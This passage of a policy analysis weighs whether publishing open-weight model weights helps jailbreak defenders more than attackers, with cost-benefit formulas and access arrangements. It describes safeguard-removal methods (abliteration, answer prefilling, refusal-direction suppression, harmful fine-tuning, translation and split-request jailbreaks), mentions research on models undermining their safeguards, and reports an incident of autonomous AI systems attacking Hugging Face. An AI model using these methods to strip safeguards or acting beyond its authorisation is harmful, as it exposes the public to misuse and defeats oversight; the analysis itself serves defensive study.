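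Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and that a defence can at best make this burdensome. It must be burdensome enough to deter the most capable person willing to share the result, since everyone else can then download it. A defence that stops 99% of people from retraining a model themselves may therefore give almost no protection if the remaining 1% publish their version.

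*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) showed that attackers may not need to retrain these models. The paper points out that the defences' designers assumed an attacker would teach the model new harmful behaviour. But an ordinary base model already contains a great deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker only has to extract it. The researchers tried two simple methods on the defended models, abliteration and writing the start of the model's answer. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence and the test.

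The same researchers propose adding abliteration to the attacks simulated in training. This reduced the success of the two methods, used separately or together, by 10% to 20%. An attack that had worked 96% of the time would still work more than three quarters of the time after a reduction of that size.

Neither method can bring out knowledge that the model never acquired, so these results don't count against filtering in the same way. Filtering therefore looks like the more promising defence for open models, at least in fields such as biology where developers can remove a whole subject without ruining the model for other work. But research on jailbreaks has contributed little to it. Adversarial training, ReFAT and circuit breakers change the behaviour of a model that already has the knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can change that behaviour again.

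### A release can't be undone

Developers of closed models can correct their mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

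The same difference applies to new defences. A developer can add a probe to a closed model's service that covers every user. A company that hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro could similarly add a filter or stop customers from writing the start of an answer. That would prevent some casual misuse, so defensive research on open models can help protect those models when the operator wants it. But a determined attacker would choose a less careful host, or rent hardware and run a private copy without these restrictions.

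New attacks also work on old copies of a model. Research published in 2024 on the refusal direction made it easier to remove safeguards from models that people had downloaded the year before, and later discoveries will do the same for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Better agent software and cheaper chips could also make the released weights more useful to attackers than they were at release.

How long the harm lasts probably depends on the field. A model that can exploit the software of 2026 becomes less dangerous as people fix that software, although many organisations rarely update their old systems. Instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date in the same way. If a developer underestimates a model's hacking ability, defenders may therefore be able to partly repair the mistake over the next few years, but this may not be possible for biological ability.

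## Could the same research be done without releasing weights?

Nobody can undo a release, so it matters whether defenders could have done the same research without one. Developers can let outsiders work on a model's internals without publishing its weights. Where researchers did need published weights, an older or smaller open model may have worked as well as the newest one.

### What researchers do with the weights

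Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined what researchers do with open models that they can't do with closed ones. Their study is the source of CSET's finding that users of closed models did little except prompt them. It covers eight families of open models released between 2019 and April 2024, including Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen and Llama 3. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they gathered 137 papers that used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

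Fine-tuning was the most common use of the weights, appearing in 67% of the 258 papers. Researchers examined a model's internals in 27% of the papers and compressed a model in 27%, usually to run it on cheaper hardware. Many papers involved more than one of these uses. For example, a group in Singapore built a jailbreak defence by finding the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered most for safety and then editing those layers.

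Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but these services are too limited for most of this work. In June 2025, OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 MB of training data, offered three training methods with a few settings, and reported only the loss and accuracy. It could not run ReFAT, which suppresses a direction in the model's activations during training. Only eight of the 137 closed-model papers involved fine-tuning, and Miller and colleagues had to look beyond their main sample to find them.

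The figure of 258 does not show how much research depends on weights, because the study deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. The study also compared each use with what OpenAI's service offered, not with what a developer could offer. It counted papers on preference optimization as needing weights because OpenAI didn't yet support that method. By June 2025 OpenAI did support it, though the company had also halved the limit on training data. The need for published weights therefore depends partly on companies' product decisions, and Miller and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to limit outside access.

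Some safety research can be done through a commercial service. One group used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of adversarial examples, and the model became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training on more than 50,000 harmless examples also weakened its refusals. But repairing this weakness would have taken far more access than exposing it did, since a defender may need to change how the training works.

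Michaelov and colleagues explain that the access a researcher needs depends on what the study is meant to show. One working prompt is enough to prove that a closed model has a jailbreak. Comparing the robustness of two models also requires fixed versions and a way to separate each model from the filters and hidden instructions around it. Explaining a refusal by what happens inside the model requires access to its internals and sometimes its training data.

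### Which models the defences used

Most research with open models uses small ones. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, an audit from November 2026, covers 74,029 computational linguistics papers published since 2018. Of the papers since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. The median size was 8 billion parameters, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of mentions with a known size. The audit covers the whole field, so it doesn't show which models jailbreak researchers use. It also counts papers that only involved prompting an open model, for which a closed one might have worked instead.

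Open weights help even researchers who only send prompts, because others can repeat their work. The audit found that a third of closed-model papers relied on at least one version that has since been shut down. In 1,348 papers, this had happened to every OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model the researchers used. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so later researchers often can't tell which model they would need.

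Very large open models reach fewer researchers. The audit measures this with the Gini index, which is 0 if all institutions use a type of model equally and close to 1 if one institution accounts for nearly all the use. In 2026, it was about 0.83 for open models with up to 10 billion parameters and 0.90 for those with more than 70 billion. Hardware is probably one reason. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB of memory, while one with a trillion takes up 2,000 GB, enough to fill 25 A100 chips with 80 GB each before any training starts.

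The best-known defence research also used small models. All five works in the table appeared in 2024. The dates are for the first release in each model family, and most are from Miller and colleagues.

| Work | Main model families | Parameters | Family first released |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Mistral | 7 billion | October 2023 |
| Refusal direction | Llama 2, Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 3 | 1.8 to 72 billion | July 2023 to April 2024 |
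| Circuit breakers | Mistral, Llama 3 | 7 and 8 billion | October 2023, April 2024 |
| Latent adversarial training | Llama 2, Llama 3 | 7 and 8 billion | July 2023, April 2024 |
| ReFAT | Mistral, Gemma, Llama 3 | 7 and 8 billion | October 2023, February 2024, April 2024 |

The research depended on having some open models, but not on any particular one. If Meta had never released Llama 3, all five groups could have made the same discoveries at about the same time, because R2D2 came out before Llama 3 and the other four groups also reported their main finding on at least one older family. Much the same is true of every other family in the table, since R2D2's inventors could have trained Llama 2 instead of Mistral. But if no company had released any capable model, only the staff of a few developers could have done this work.

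Testing on Llama 3 was still informative, because Zou and colleagues had to adapt circuit breakers to a model that already refused harmful requests well. Closed developers' models also do this, so the test was more useful to those developers than another run on Mistral would have been.

Researchers also use newer open models as tools to write the harmful examples that defenders train on, play the attacker, and judge the answers. A closed provider might block any of these uses. According to the audit, safeguards on closed models can already hinder scientists in biology or chemistry, and a jailbreak researcher looks even more like an attacker. But these tools don't have to be frontier models either. The adaptive attacker that Simko and colleagues trained had only 8 billion parameters.

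Releasing a large model can help small laboratories if somebody compresses it. Miller and colleagues describe how NVIDIA researchers shrank a Mistral model from 12 to 8 billion parameters and published the weights of the smaller model, which outperformed others of similar size.

### Do findings on small models carry over?

A defence that works on a model with 8 billion parameters may fail on one with hundreds of billions. If that is common, research on small models is less useful than it seems, and defenders have a stronger case for using large ones.

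Some findings have held across model sizes or in both open and closed models. Mazeika and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no correlation between size and robustness to jailbreaks. The refusal direction controlled refusal in models of very different sizes. Fine-tuning weakened refusals in both the open Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Probes, which outside researchers study mainly on small open models, also work on Claude and Gemini.

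These results are mostly about weaknesses and ways of detecting harm, and there is less evidence on defences that retrain the model. After *MixAT*'s training, Qwen2.5 32B was more robust than Llama 3 8B, but the models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

Results can differ just as much between models of the same size, as they did when Simko and colleagues tested honeypots on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B. A defender might therefore learn more by testing a method on small models from five developers than on one large model.

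A cleaner test of scale would apply one defence to small, medium and large models from a single family and give the attacker the same resources each time. None of the defence papers in the table did this. The weights for such a test have been public for years, because the Llama 3 family goes up to 405 billion parameters. If the cost grows in proportion to size, the circuit breaker training that took 20 minutes on an A100 would take

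$$\frac{405}{8}\times 20\ \text{minutes}\approx 17\ \text{hours}$$

on the same kind of chip. R2D2, which took 128 chip-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, would take about 7,400. At the price implied by *MixAT*'s cost estimate, that is roughly $11,000. The real cost would be higher, because researchers would have to spread the model over many chips, and the attacks would cost extra. A well-funded university group could still afford it. The lack of evidence about scale is therefore a weak argument for releasing another frontier model.

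A better argument is that some attacks work only on capable models. When Vicuna was given requests translated into Zulu, for example, it only translated them back into English, but a model that knew Zulu better might have answered them. A weak model would probably also fail to reassemble a request split across a computer program, the trick that got past Anthropic's early classifiers. A defence that stops every attack on a small model may therefore have been tested only on attacks that the model could follow.

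New types of model create the same problem. Nobody could have used Llama 2 to study how a reasoning model handles a jailbreak while it thinks, because Llama 2 wasn't trained to reason before answering. Nor could anyone have used it to discover that a probe fails on prompts of 100,000 tokens, because it accepts only about 4,000. The first good open-weight model with a new ability can therefore let defenders outside the large companies study a subject they couldn't before, while the tenth adds much less. The first doesn't have to be at the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, reasons before it answers and is small enough for many university laboratories to run.

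### Access without a download

The arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, in which outsiders can run any experiment on a model but can't copy it, would cover much of this research. Take the refusal direction again. For gpt-oss-120b, a researcher would send 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and get back one activation per layer for each:

$$256\times 36\times 2{,}880\approx 26.5\ \text{million numbers}$$

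That is about 53 MB, smaller than many video clips. To test whether the direction controls refusal, the researcher would also need to change activations through the interface. For ReFAT or circuit breakers, the researcher would need to run custom training code on a separate copy of the model.

An interface like this would be easy to misuse, because attackers also suppress the refusal direction to remove an open model's refusals. The developer would have to check who its users are and watch what they do. It could cut off anyone who abused the access, which it couldn't do with downloaded weights, though perhaps only after the model had given some harmful answers. Miller and colleagues also note that deeper access could expose more of a company's intellectual property, which gives the company another reason not to offer it.

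Researchers would also need assurances that the model will stay the same. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give credible guarantees of both. They know of no provider that does all this. Governments can also interrupt hosted access. The audit cites the US government's suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. A laboratory with its own copy of Llama 2 doesn't run that risk.

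Another possibility is to widen access in steps. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists a monitored interface, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as possible stages. The company would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported it. It acknowledges that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that each stage also gives access to more people who might misuse the model. The stages would also have to pass quickly, or defenders would be studying a model that attackers had already moved beyond.

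Staged access would work fairly well for developing defences. Vetted groups could spend several months trying probes or adversarial training on a new model before anyone could strip its safeguards. But until the company releases the weights, it chooses who can check the results.

The company's releases don't show how well the full sequence would work for a dangerous model. It gave four outside organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling, then published the weights because it judged that they added no material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. A model that did add such risk would be a harder case, and the company might have to keep defenders at an early stage of the sequence for a long time.

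### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. It wants evaluators to see this information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it can't veto their reports.

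Redactions can still remove most of the evidence a reader would need to check a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not jailbreaks. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would have to trust that of researchers studying Llama 3.

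OpenAI began a narrower programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scope of their access. She said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also notes the lack of standards, and adds that there is no settled way to fund this work.

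Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning, to internal tests and to records of earlier training runs. Transluce's staff can run some of their own tests, but the list doesn't mention gradients, activations or retraining. With this access, they could find out whether a safeguard works but probably couldn't develop a new one like ReFAT.

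Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supports its independence. But OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, can request redactions, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models used only internally. Transluce will give the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI declined.

Embedded evaluators can also learn things that published weights don't reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Most open-weight releases include only finished models, although OLMo-2 is an exception. An evaluator inside a company might also be able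 to test a closed model with its filters switched off, which would help explain why jailbreaks transfer so poorly to Claude.

| Arrangement | Depth of access | Number of researchers | Independence | Can outsiders repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Any experiment on the released model | Anyone with the hardware | No approval needed | Yes, from a stored copy |
| Research interface | Potentially activations, gradients and retraining | Those the developer approves | Developer can end access | Only if the developer keeps the version and admits them |
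| Staged release | Increases at each stage | Increases at each stage | Developer chooses the early users | Fully, once the weights are out |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and confidential information | Six | No veto, but some redactions | No |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models and records | Staff of four organisations | OpenAI sets the scope and can redact | No |

The small number of people with access matters most for inventing defences and correcting mistakes. Many groups tried different ideas on open models, and most of the defences that looked strong at first turned out to be weak. Six people with excellent access could not have tried as many ideas. Schwinn and Geisler did not need permission to attack circuit breakers or publish the result. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter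 alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Embedded access would be more useful for finishing work that others had started on open models. A university group could develop a defence on several small models and publish it so that anyone could attack it. If the defence survived, a team inside a closed developer could train it into a much larger model and repeat the attacks with the filters off. The team could publish the attack success rate without revealing much that a competitor could use. Transluce would have to ask for more access than its terms list, and OpenAI would decide whether to grant it.

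## How should the benefits and harms of a release be counted?

The benefits and harms of releasing a model should be compared with what would have happened without the release. Researchers could have done some of the work on jailbreak defences without published weights, and much of the rest with older or smaller open models, so counting every paper that used the model would overstate the benefit. Counting every attack made with it would likewise overstate the harm.

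### An account for one release

One way to write the comparison is

$$\text{net benefit}=\sum_{d} n_d\,a_d\,h_d\;-\;(M+T)$$

The defensive value is the sum of *n* × *a* × *h* over every defence *d*, where *n* is the chance that the defence needed this release, *a* is the chance that somebody adopts it and it holds, and *h* is the harm it then averts. The attack uplift is *M* + *T*, where *M* is the additional harm that attackers do with the released model itself and *T* is the additional harm they do by using it to prepare jailbreaks for closed models.

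A defence needed the release if, without the release, the defence would not exist or would have come later. If it would have come later, *h* counts only the harm averted during the delay. For example, if a defence averts 100 units of harm a year and the release brings it forward by three months, *h* is 25, however long the defence stays in use. The main evidence on *n* is which other models researchers could have used at the time, and whether a developer was working on the same idea with its own models. For the best-known defences of 2024, *n* is low for any single model family, because researchers could have used another.

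The factor *a* is the chance that a company adopts a defence multiplied by the chance that the defence holds once adopted. If those chances are 40% and 50%, *a* is 20%. Evidence about adoption comes from developers' descriptions of their own systems, such as Google's account of its probes. Evidence about whether a defence holds comes from adaptive attacks, preferably by people who didn't invent it. Few defences have both kinds of evidence. How well a defence holds also depends on the attacker. Circuit breakers on Llama 3 denied a weak attacker most usable help but failed on every request against a strong one. An analyst can therefore do the calculation separately for weak and strong attackers.

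The harm averted is the hardest of the three to estimate. Even if a benchmark shows that a defence cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 10%, the estimate still depends on how many people attempt real harm, how much damage each would do, and what they do after failing, none of which the benchmark measures. Someone refused by a closed model may instead download an open model whose safeguards have been removed. Releasing a capable open model can therefore lower *h* for every defence on closed models, an effect that an analyst who looks at one defence at a time will easily miss.

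For *M*, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple model of how much a release adds for different groups. Without the release, a group *i* eventually gets an adequate substitute, perhaps by stealing one or by waiting for a competitor to publish. If this happens at a constant rate of *λ* per year, the capability that the release adds, measured *t* years later, is on average

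$$\Delta C_i = q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With Commey's illustrative rates, a well-resourced attacker (*λ* = 0.95) has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and an ordinary defender (*λ* = 0.70) has a 50% chance. For an opportunistic attacker with almost no other route, the chance is close to 100%. Withholding a model may therefore do little to stop a state agency but a lot to stop people who only use what they can download.

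In this example, if the model is equally useful to both, the defender gains more from the release than the well-resourced attacker, because the defender would otherwise wait longer for a substitute. But in another of Commey's examples, attackers gain slightly more (0.68 compared with 0.61) because the model is five times as useful to them, even though defenders are again slower to find a substitute.

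Developers rarely collect the evidence needed to estimate *M*. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against four criteria for evaluations suited to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

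Where the evidence exists, the estimated harm of a release depends on the baseline. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Two existing open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. Gpt-oss added little dangerous capability compared with the open models of August 2025, and only this comparison measures the effect of that one release. Comparing it with a world without capable open models would credit it with a great deal of capability that was already available.

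*T* is how much more harm attackers do through closed models with the new surrogate than they would with older surrogates or none. Published transfer rates cover only attackers who have a surrogate, so at best they set an upper limit on *T*.

### Two sums with invented numbers

All the numbers in the table below are invented, and a unit is an arbitrary amount of harm. The small model is one of the first capable open models. The frontier model comes out when similar open models are already available. Each defence averts five times as much harm in the frontier column, on the assumption that misuse of more capable models does more damage. Direct misuse is the total harm attackers do with the model, multiplied by the share they could not have done without it.

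| | Small early model | Frontier model with similar ones available |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (*n* × *a* × *h*) | 0.30 × 0.05 × 200 = 3 | 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1 |
| Probe design (*n* × *a* × *h*) | 0.20 × 0.50 × 100 = 10 | 0.02 × 0.50 × 500 = 5 |
| Better adaptive tests (*n* × *a* × *h*) | 0.40 × 0.25 × 50 = 5 | 0.04 × 0.25 × 250 = 2.5 |
| **Defensive value** | **18** | **8.5** |
| Direct misuse (*M*) | 5 × 0.80 = 4 | 400 × 0.10 = 40 |
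| Transfer (*T*) | 5 | 5 |
| **Attack uplift** | **9** | **45** |
| **Net benefit** | **+9** | **−36.5** |

The positive result for the small model depends on the probe. If closed developers would have built the same probe just as soon without an open model, *n* is zero in that row, defensive value falls to 8, and the net benefit is −1. This is plausible because Google and Anthropic could always read the activations of their own models.

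The negative result for the frontier model is harder to overturn. Existing models would have to account for more than 99% of the direct misuse instead of 90%. The result could also change if the model were the first open one with an ability defenders need to study, such as reasoning before it answers, because the chances in the *n* column would then be higher. But to break even, they would have to rise more than fivefold, from 2% to about 11% and from 4% to about 21%.

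When similar models are already available, a release has smaller benefits and smaller harms. If their availability cut everything in the first column to a tenth, the result would be 1.8 − 0.9 = +0.9, with the same sign as before. The availability of similar models can therefore show that a release matters little, but not that it does more good than harm. To show that, one would need to know whether the benefits or the harms shrink more.

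For jailbreak research, the defensive benefit of each additional open-weight release probably shrinks faster than the harm. Researchers can usually work with any model that has the right properties, while some attackers benefit from even a modest increase in capability. Commey's argument supports release, because well-resourced attackers can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries while small defenders cannot. But small defenders can download an existing open model as easily as anyone else, so the argument is stronger for the first capable open model than for later ones.

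Published calculations are just as sensitive to their assumptions. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen assumptions, publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. When Commey changed only how widely the assumptions could vary, the share for controlled access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3%. Commey stresses that these shares aren't probabilities. Nobody has measured several of the most important inputs, including the number of attackers that only a public release would enable.

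The account above is also unbalanced, because *M* includes every kind of misuse but the benefits include only defences against jailbreaks. A negative total therefore doesn't mean that a release is bad overall. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists benefits such as competition, innovation and a wider choice over how models should behave, none of which appears in the table. If people averted 40 units of harm by using the frontier model to repair software, its total would rise to +3.5.

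### Errors in counting

Circuit breakers can't be counted as a benefit of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the method is two years older than the model. Only future defences can be counted. Past research gives some reason to expect more research, but not to expect that the next defence will need this particular model.

Counting releases one at a time can also give them too little credit. Suppose researchers could have developed a defence worth 100 units using any one of five open model families. Each family has a marginal benefit of zero, because the other four would have been enough, but removing all five would lose the full 100. Adding up marginal benefits can therefore miss the value of having open models at all, just as adding up marginal harms can miss risk that builds up over many releases. A company deciding whether to release one model should count that model's marginal effects, but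 a government considering a rule for every model should compare a world with open models to one without them, and may reach a different answer.

Defences that later fail distort the sum when *a* is set too high. For a defence with *n* = 20%, *h* = 200 and a 30% chance of adoption, a reader of the original circuit breaker results might have assumed a 90% chance of holding, which gives a value of 10.8. After an adaptive attacker beat the defence on every request, a 5% chance of holding against determined attackers would be more reasonable, and the value drops to 0.6. The starting estimate should also be low for a new defence that nobody has attacked yet, because adaptive attacks have beaten so many earlier ones. Discovering the failure may also have had value, but that value belongs in the row for better tests, not the row for the broken defence.

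Some harm comes from a published method and not from the weights of the model it was found on. The discovery of the refusal direction, for example, made it cheaper to strip other open models too. *M* and *T* leave this out because they cover only what attackers do with the newly released model. An analyst who credits Llama 2 with defences that grew out of the finding should also subtract

$$\sum_k n_k\,u_k$$

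where *n* is the chance that attack method *k* needed the release and *u* is the harm the method adds through other models.

Commey cites earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Two of their factors are whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. Developers can respond to research on the refusal direction by fixing closed models, but they can do little about copies that people have already downloaded. Another reason to give the harm from publishing a method its own row is that researchers can sometimes keep a dangerous method private even when the weights are public.

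The benefit of a defence that reduces misuse of the released model is easy to count twice. Suppose a release would cause 30 units of misuse, but a defence against tampering, developed for that model, prevents 20 of them. The net result is −10. An analyst who enters the remaining 10 units as *M* and also credits the defence with 20 gets +10. The correct result comes from either setting *M* to 30 and crediting the defence with 20, or setting *M* to 10 and crediting it with nothing.

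The most tempting error may be to change the baseline between counting benefits and counting harms. Someone could compare the frontier model's benefits with a world that has no open models, and its harms with a world that already has similar ones. In the table, this means using the small model's higher values of *n* in the frontier column, which raises defensive value from 8.5 to 90 and the net benefit from −36.5 to +45. A critic can make the opposite mistake by attributing all 400 units of misuse to the release while counting only its marginal benefits, which gives a net benefit of −396.5.

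### Who gains, who pays and when

Even a correct total does not show who benefits and who is harmed. Defences developed on open models mainly protect closed models, so the benefits go to the companies that run those models, which did not pay for the research, and to people whom jailbreakers would otherwise have harmed. The harms fall on people such as patients at a hospital that attackers shut down with help from an open model whose safeguards had been removed. These people may have gained nothing from the research and had no say in the release. The formula allows harm averted for one person to cancel an equal harm inflicted on another. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it would require more than a slightly positive total.

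The developer's incentives differ from the public's as well. Commey writes a company's payoff as

$$U=\pi-\chi J$$

where *π* is its profit from the policy, *J* is the harm to society and *χ* is the share of the harm that the company bears. Suppose releasing the frontier model in the table brings its developer a profit equivalent to 20 units. If the developer bears 10% of the 45 units of attack uplift, its payoff is 20 − 4.5 = +15.5. It gains from a release that costs others far more than the defences are worth. The opposite failure is possible too, because a company that earns money from controlled access has little reason to care about defences that outsiders would have developed with its weights.

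Bengio and colleagues note, in discussing society's ability to withstand harm from AI, that developers would bear only part of the harm they risk causing. They add that the benefits of preparing for these risks are spread so widely that each organisation tends to invest too little. So the people who release models and the people who would have to fix the resulting problems may both do less than the total harms and benefits would justify.

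Harms also tend to come before benefits, and misuse continues after defences are in place. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release, but somebody has to invent, test and adopt a defence before it protects anyone. Mistral released its first open model in 2023, researchers used a later version of it to develop circuit breakers in 2024, and Google described its probes, which borrow from that work, in January 2026.

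How much this delay matters depends on how heavily one discounts the future. At Commey's illustrative rate of 35% a year, a benefit three years away counts for

$$e^{-0.35\times 3}\approx 0.35$$

of its full value. If the small model's 18 units of defensive value all came after three years, they would count as 6.3, which is less than 9 units of immediate uplift. At 5% a year they would count as 15.5, and the release would still look beneficial. A high rate is hard to justify if it means that later victims matter less. It's easier to justify as an allowance for the chance that a defence arrives too late to be of use.

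### Disputes about how much misuse a release adds

Much of the published disagreement about open weights is about *M*. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims an open model increases risk should go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
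4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier to produce, were already causing documented harm, and could run on a phone.

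The framework's great merit is that it excludes information anyone could find on the web. But Kapoor and colleagues recognise that an incomplete study leaves *M* unknown rather than small. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because capabilities are still rising.

The low estimate for software vulnerabilities is also less reliable now. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are less certain now that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits. The six steps are still useful for redoing the estimate, but they cover only the risks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and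 leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model.

Thinking Machines Lab used a similar comparison in an actual decision, judging Inkling against existing open models. It ran its own tests, some in 17 languages with text, images and audio, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities. The company says that finding a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", because a model that is easier to customise or run could still put an existing capability within reach of more people.

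This test measures nearly the right thing for a single release, and a company can carry it out in advance. Its weakness is that the baseline rises with every release. If twenty models in a row each add 5% to the harm attackers can do, which a developer might reasonably call immaterial, the total grows to

$$1.05^{20}\approx 2.7$$

times its original level. Comparing each new model with the open models of a fixed date as well would reveal the growth.

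*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, bases the limit on how well society can defend itself. It recommends assessing the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced attacker could make, then comparing it with defences such as software security and the screening of DNA orders. A capability that is too dangerous to release today may become acceptable once those defences improve. An open model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because developers can't monitor downloaded models.

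This is a more realistic way to estimate *M* than testing a model with its safeguards on. However, Tse and colleagues also tie the amount of testing to how close a model is to the best closed models, with only light measures for models well below them. That distance is a poor guide to marginal misuse. A model somewhat behind the best closed models may be far ahead of every other open one, and an attacker who can't use the closed models benefits from that lead. The distance also grows whenever the best closed models improve, so a model could move into the lighter category without becoming any safer. The framework's absolute limits on dangerous capabilities partly guard against this. Tse and colleagues also tell developers to weigh the benefits of a release against the risk that remains, but they give no method for doing so.

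The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves more room for judgement. According to Tse and colleagues, it accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments but recommend no policy. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

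A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. Suppose a release would bring 20 units of benefit and is equally likely to cause 5 or 25 units of harm. Releasing now gives an average net benefit of 20 − 15 = 5 units. If the developer first finds out how much harm the release would cause, and releases the model only if the harm is 5, the net benefit is 15 half the time and zero otherwise, an average of 7.5. Waiting is therefore better if the delay loses less than 2.5 units of benefit. However, the developer may learn very little by waiting, because laboratory tests can't measure how many people will misuse a model, and some of the evidence appears only after somebody releases one.

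### Disputes about what defenders gain

Other positions rest on the defensive benefits of release. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The resulting paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), concludes that openness can improve safety because outsiders can examine models and many groups can build their own protections. François, Péran and colleagues expect open releases to lead to defences that would not otherwise exist, and people to adopt them.

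François and colleagues' best argument is a comparison with computer security. They quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway. Open tools have helped people find and fix many flaws. But a software company can send a fix to its users, while nobody can make the owner of a downloaded model install a better safeguard. And if attackers would have an equivalent model anyway, researchers often would too, which lowers *n* as well as *M*. François and colleagues also acknowledge that defences against some attacks remain limited, so wide scrutiny hasn't yet produced all the protection they hope for.

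The broadest claim that open weights help defenders comes from *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an industry letter dated 24 July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because those models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing. They also acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace.

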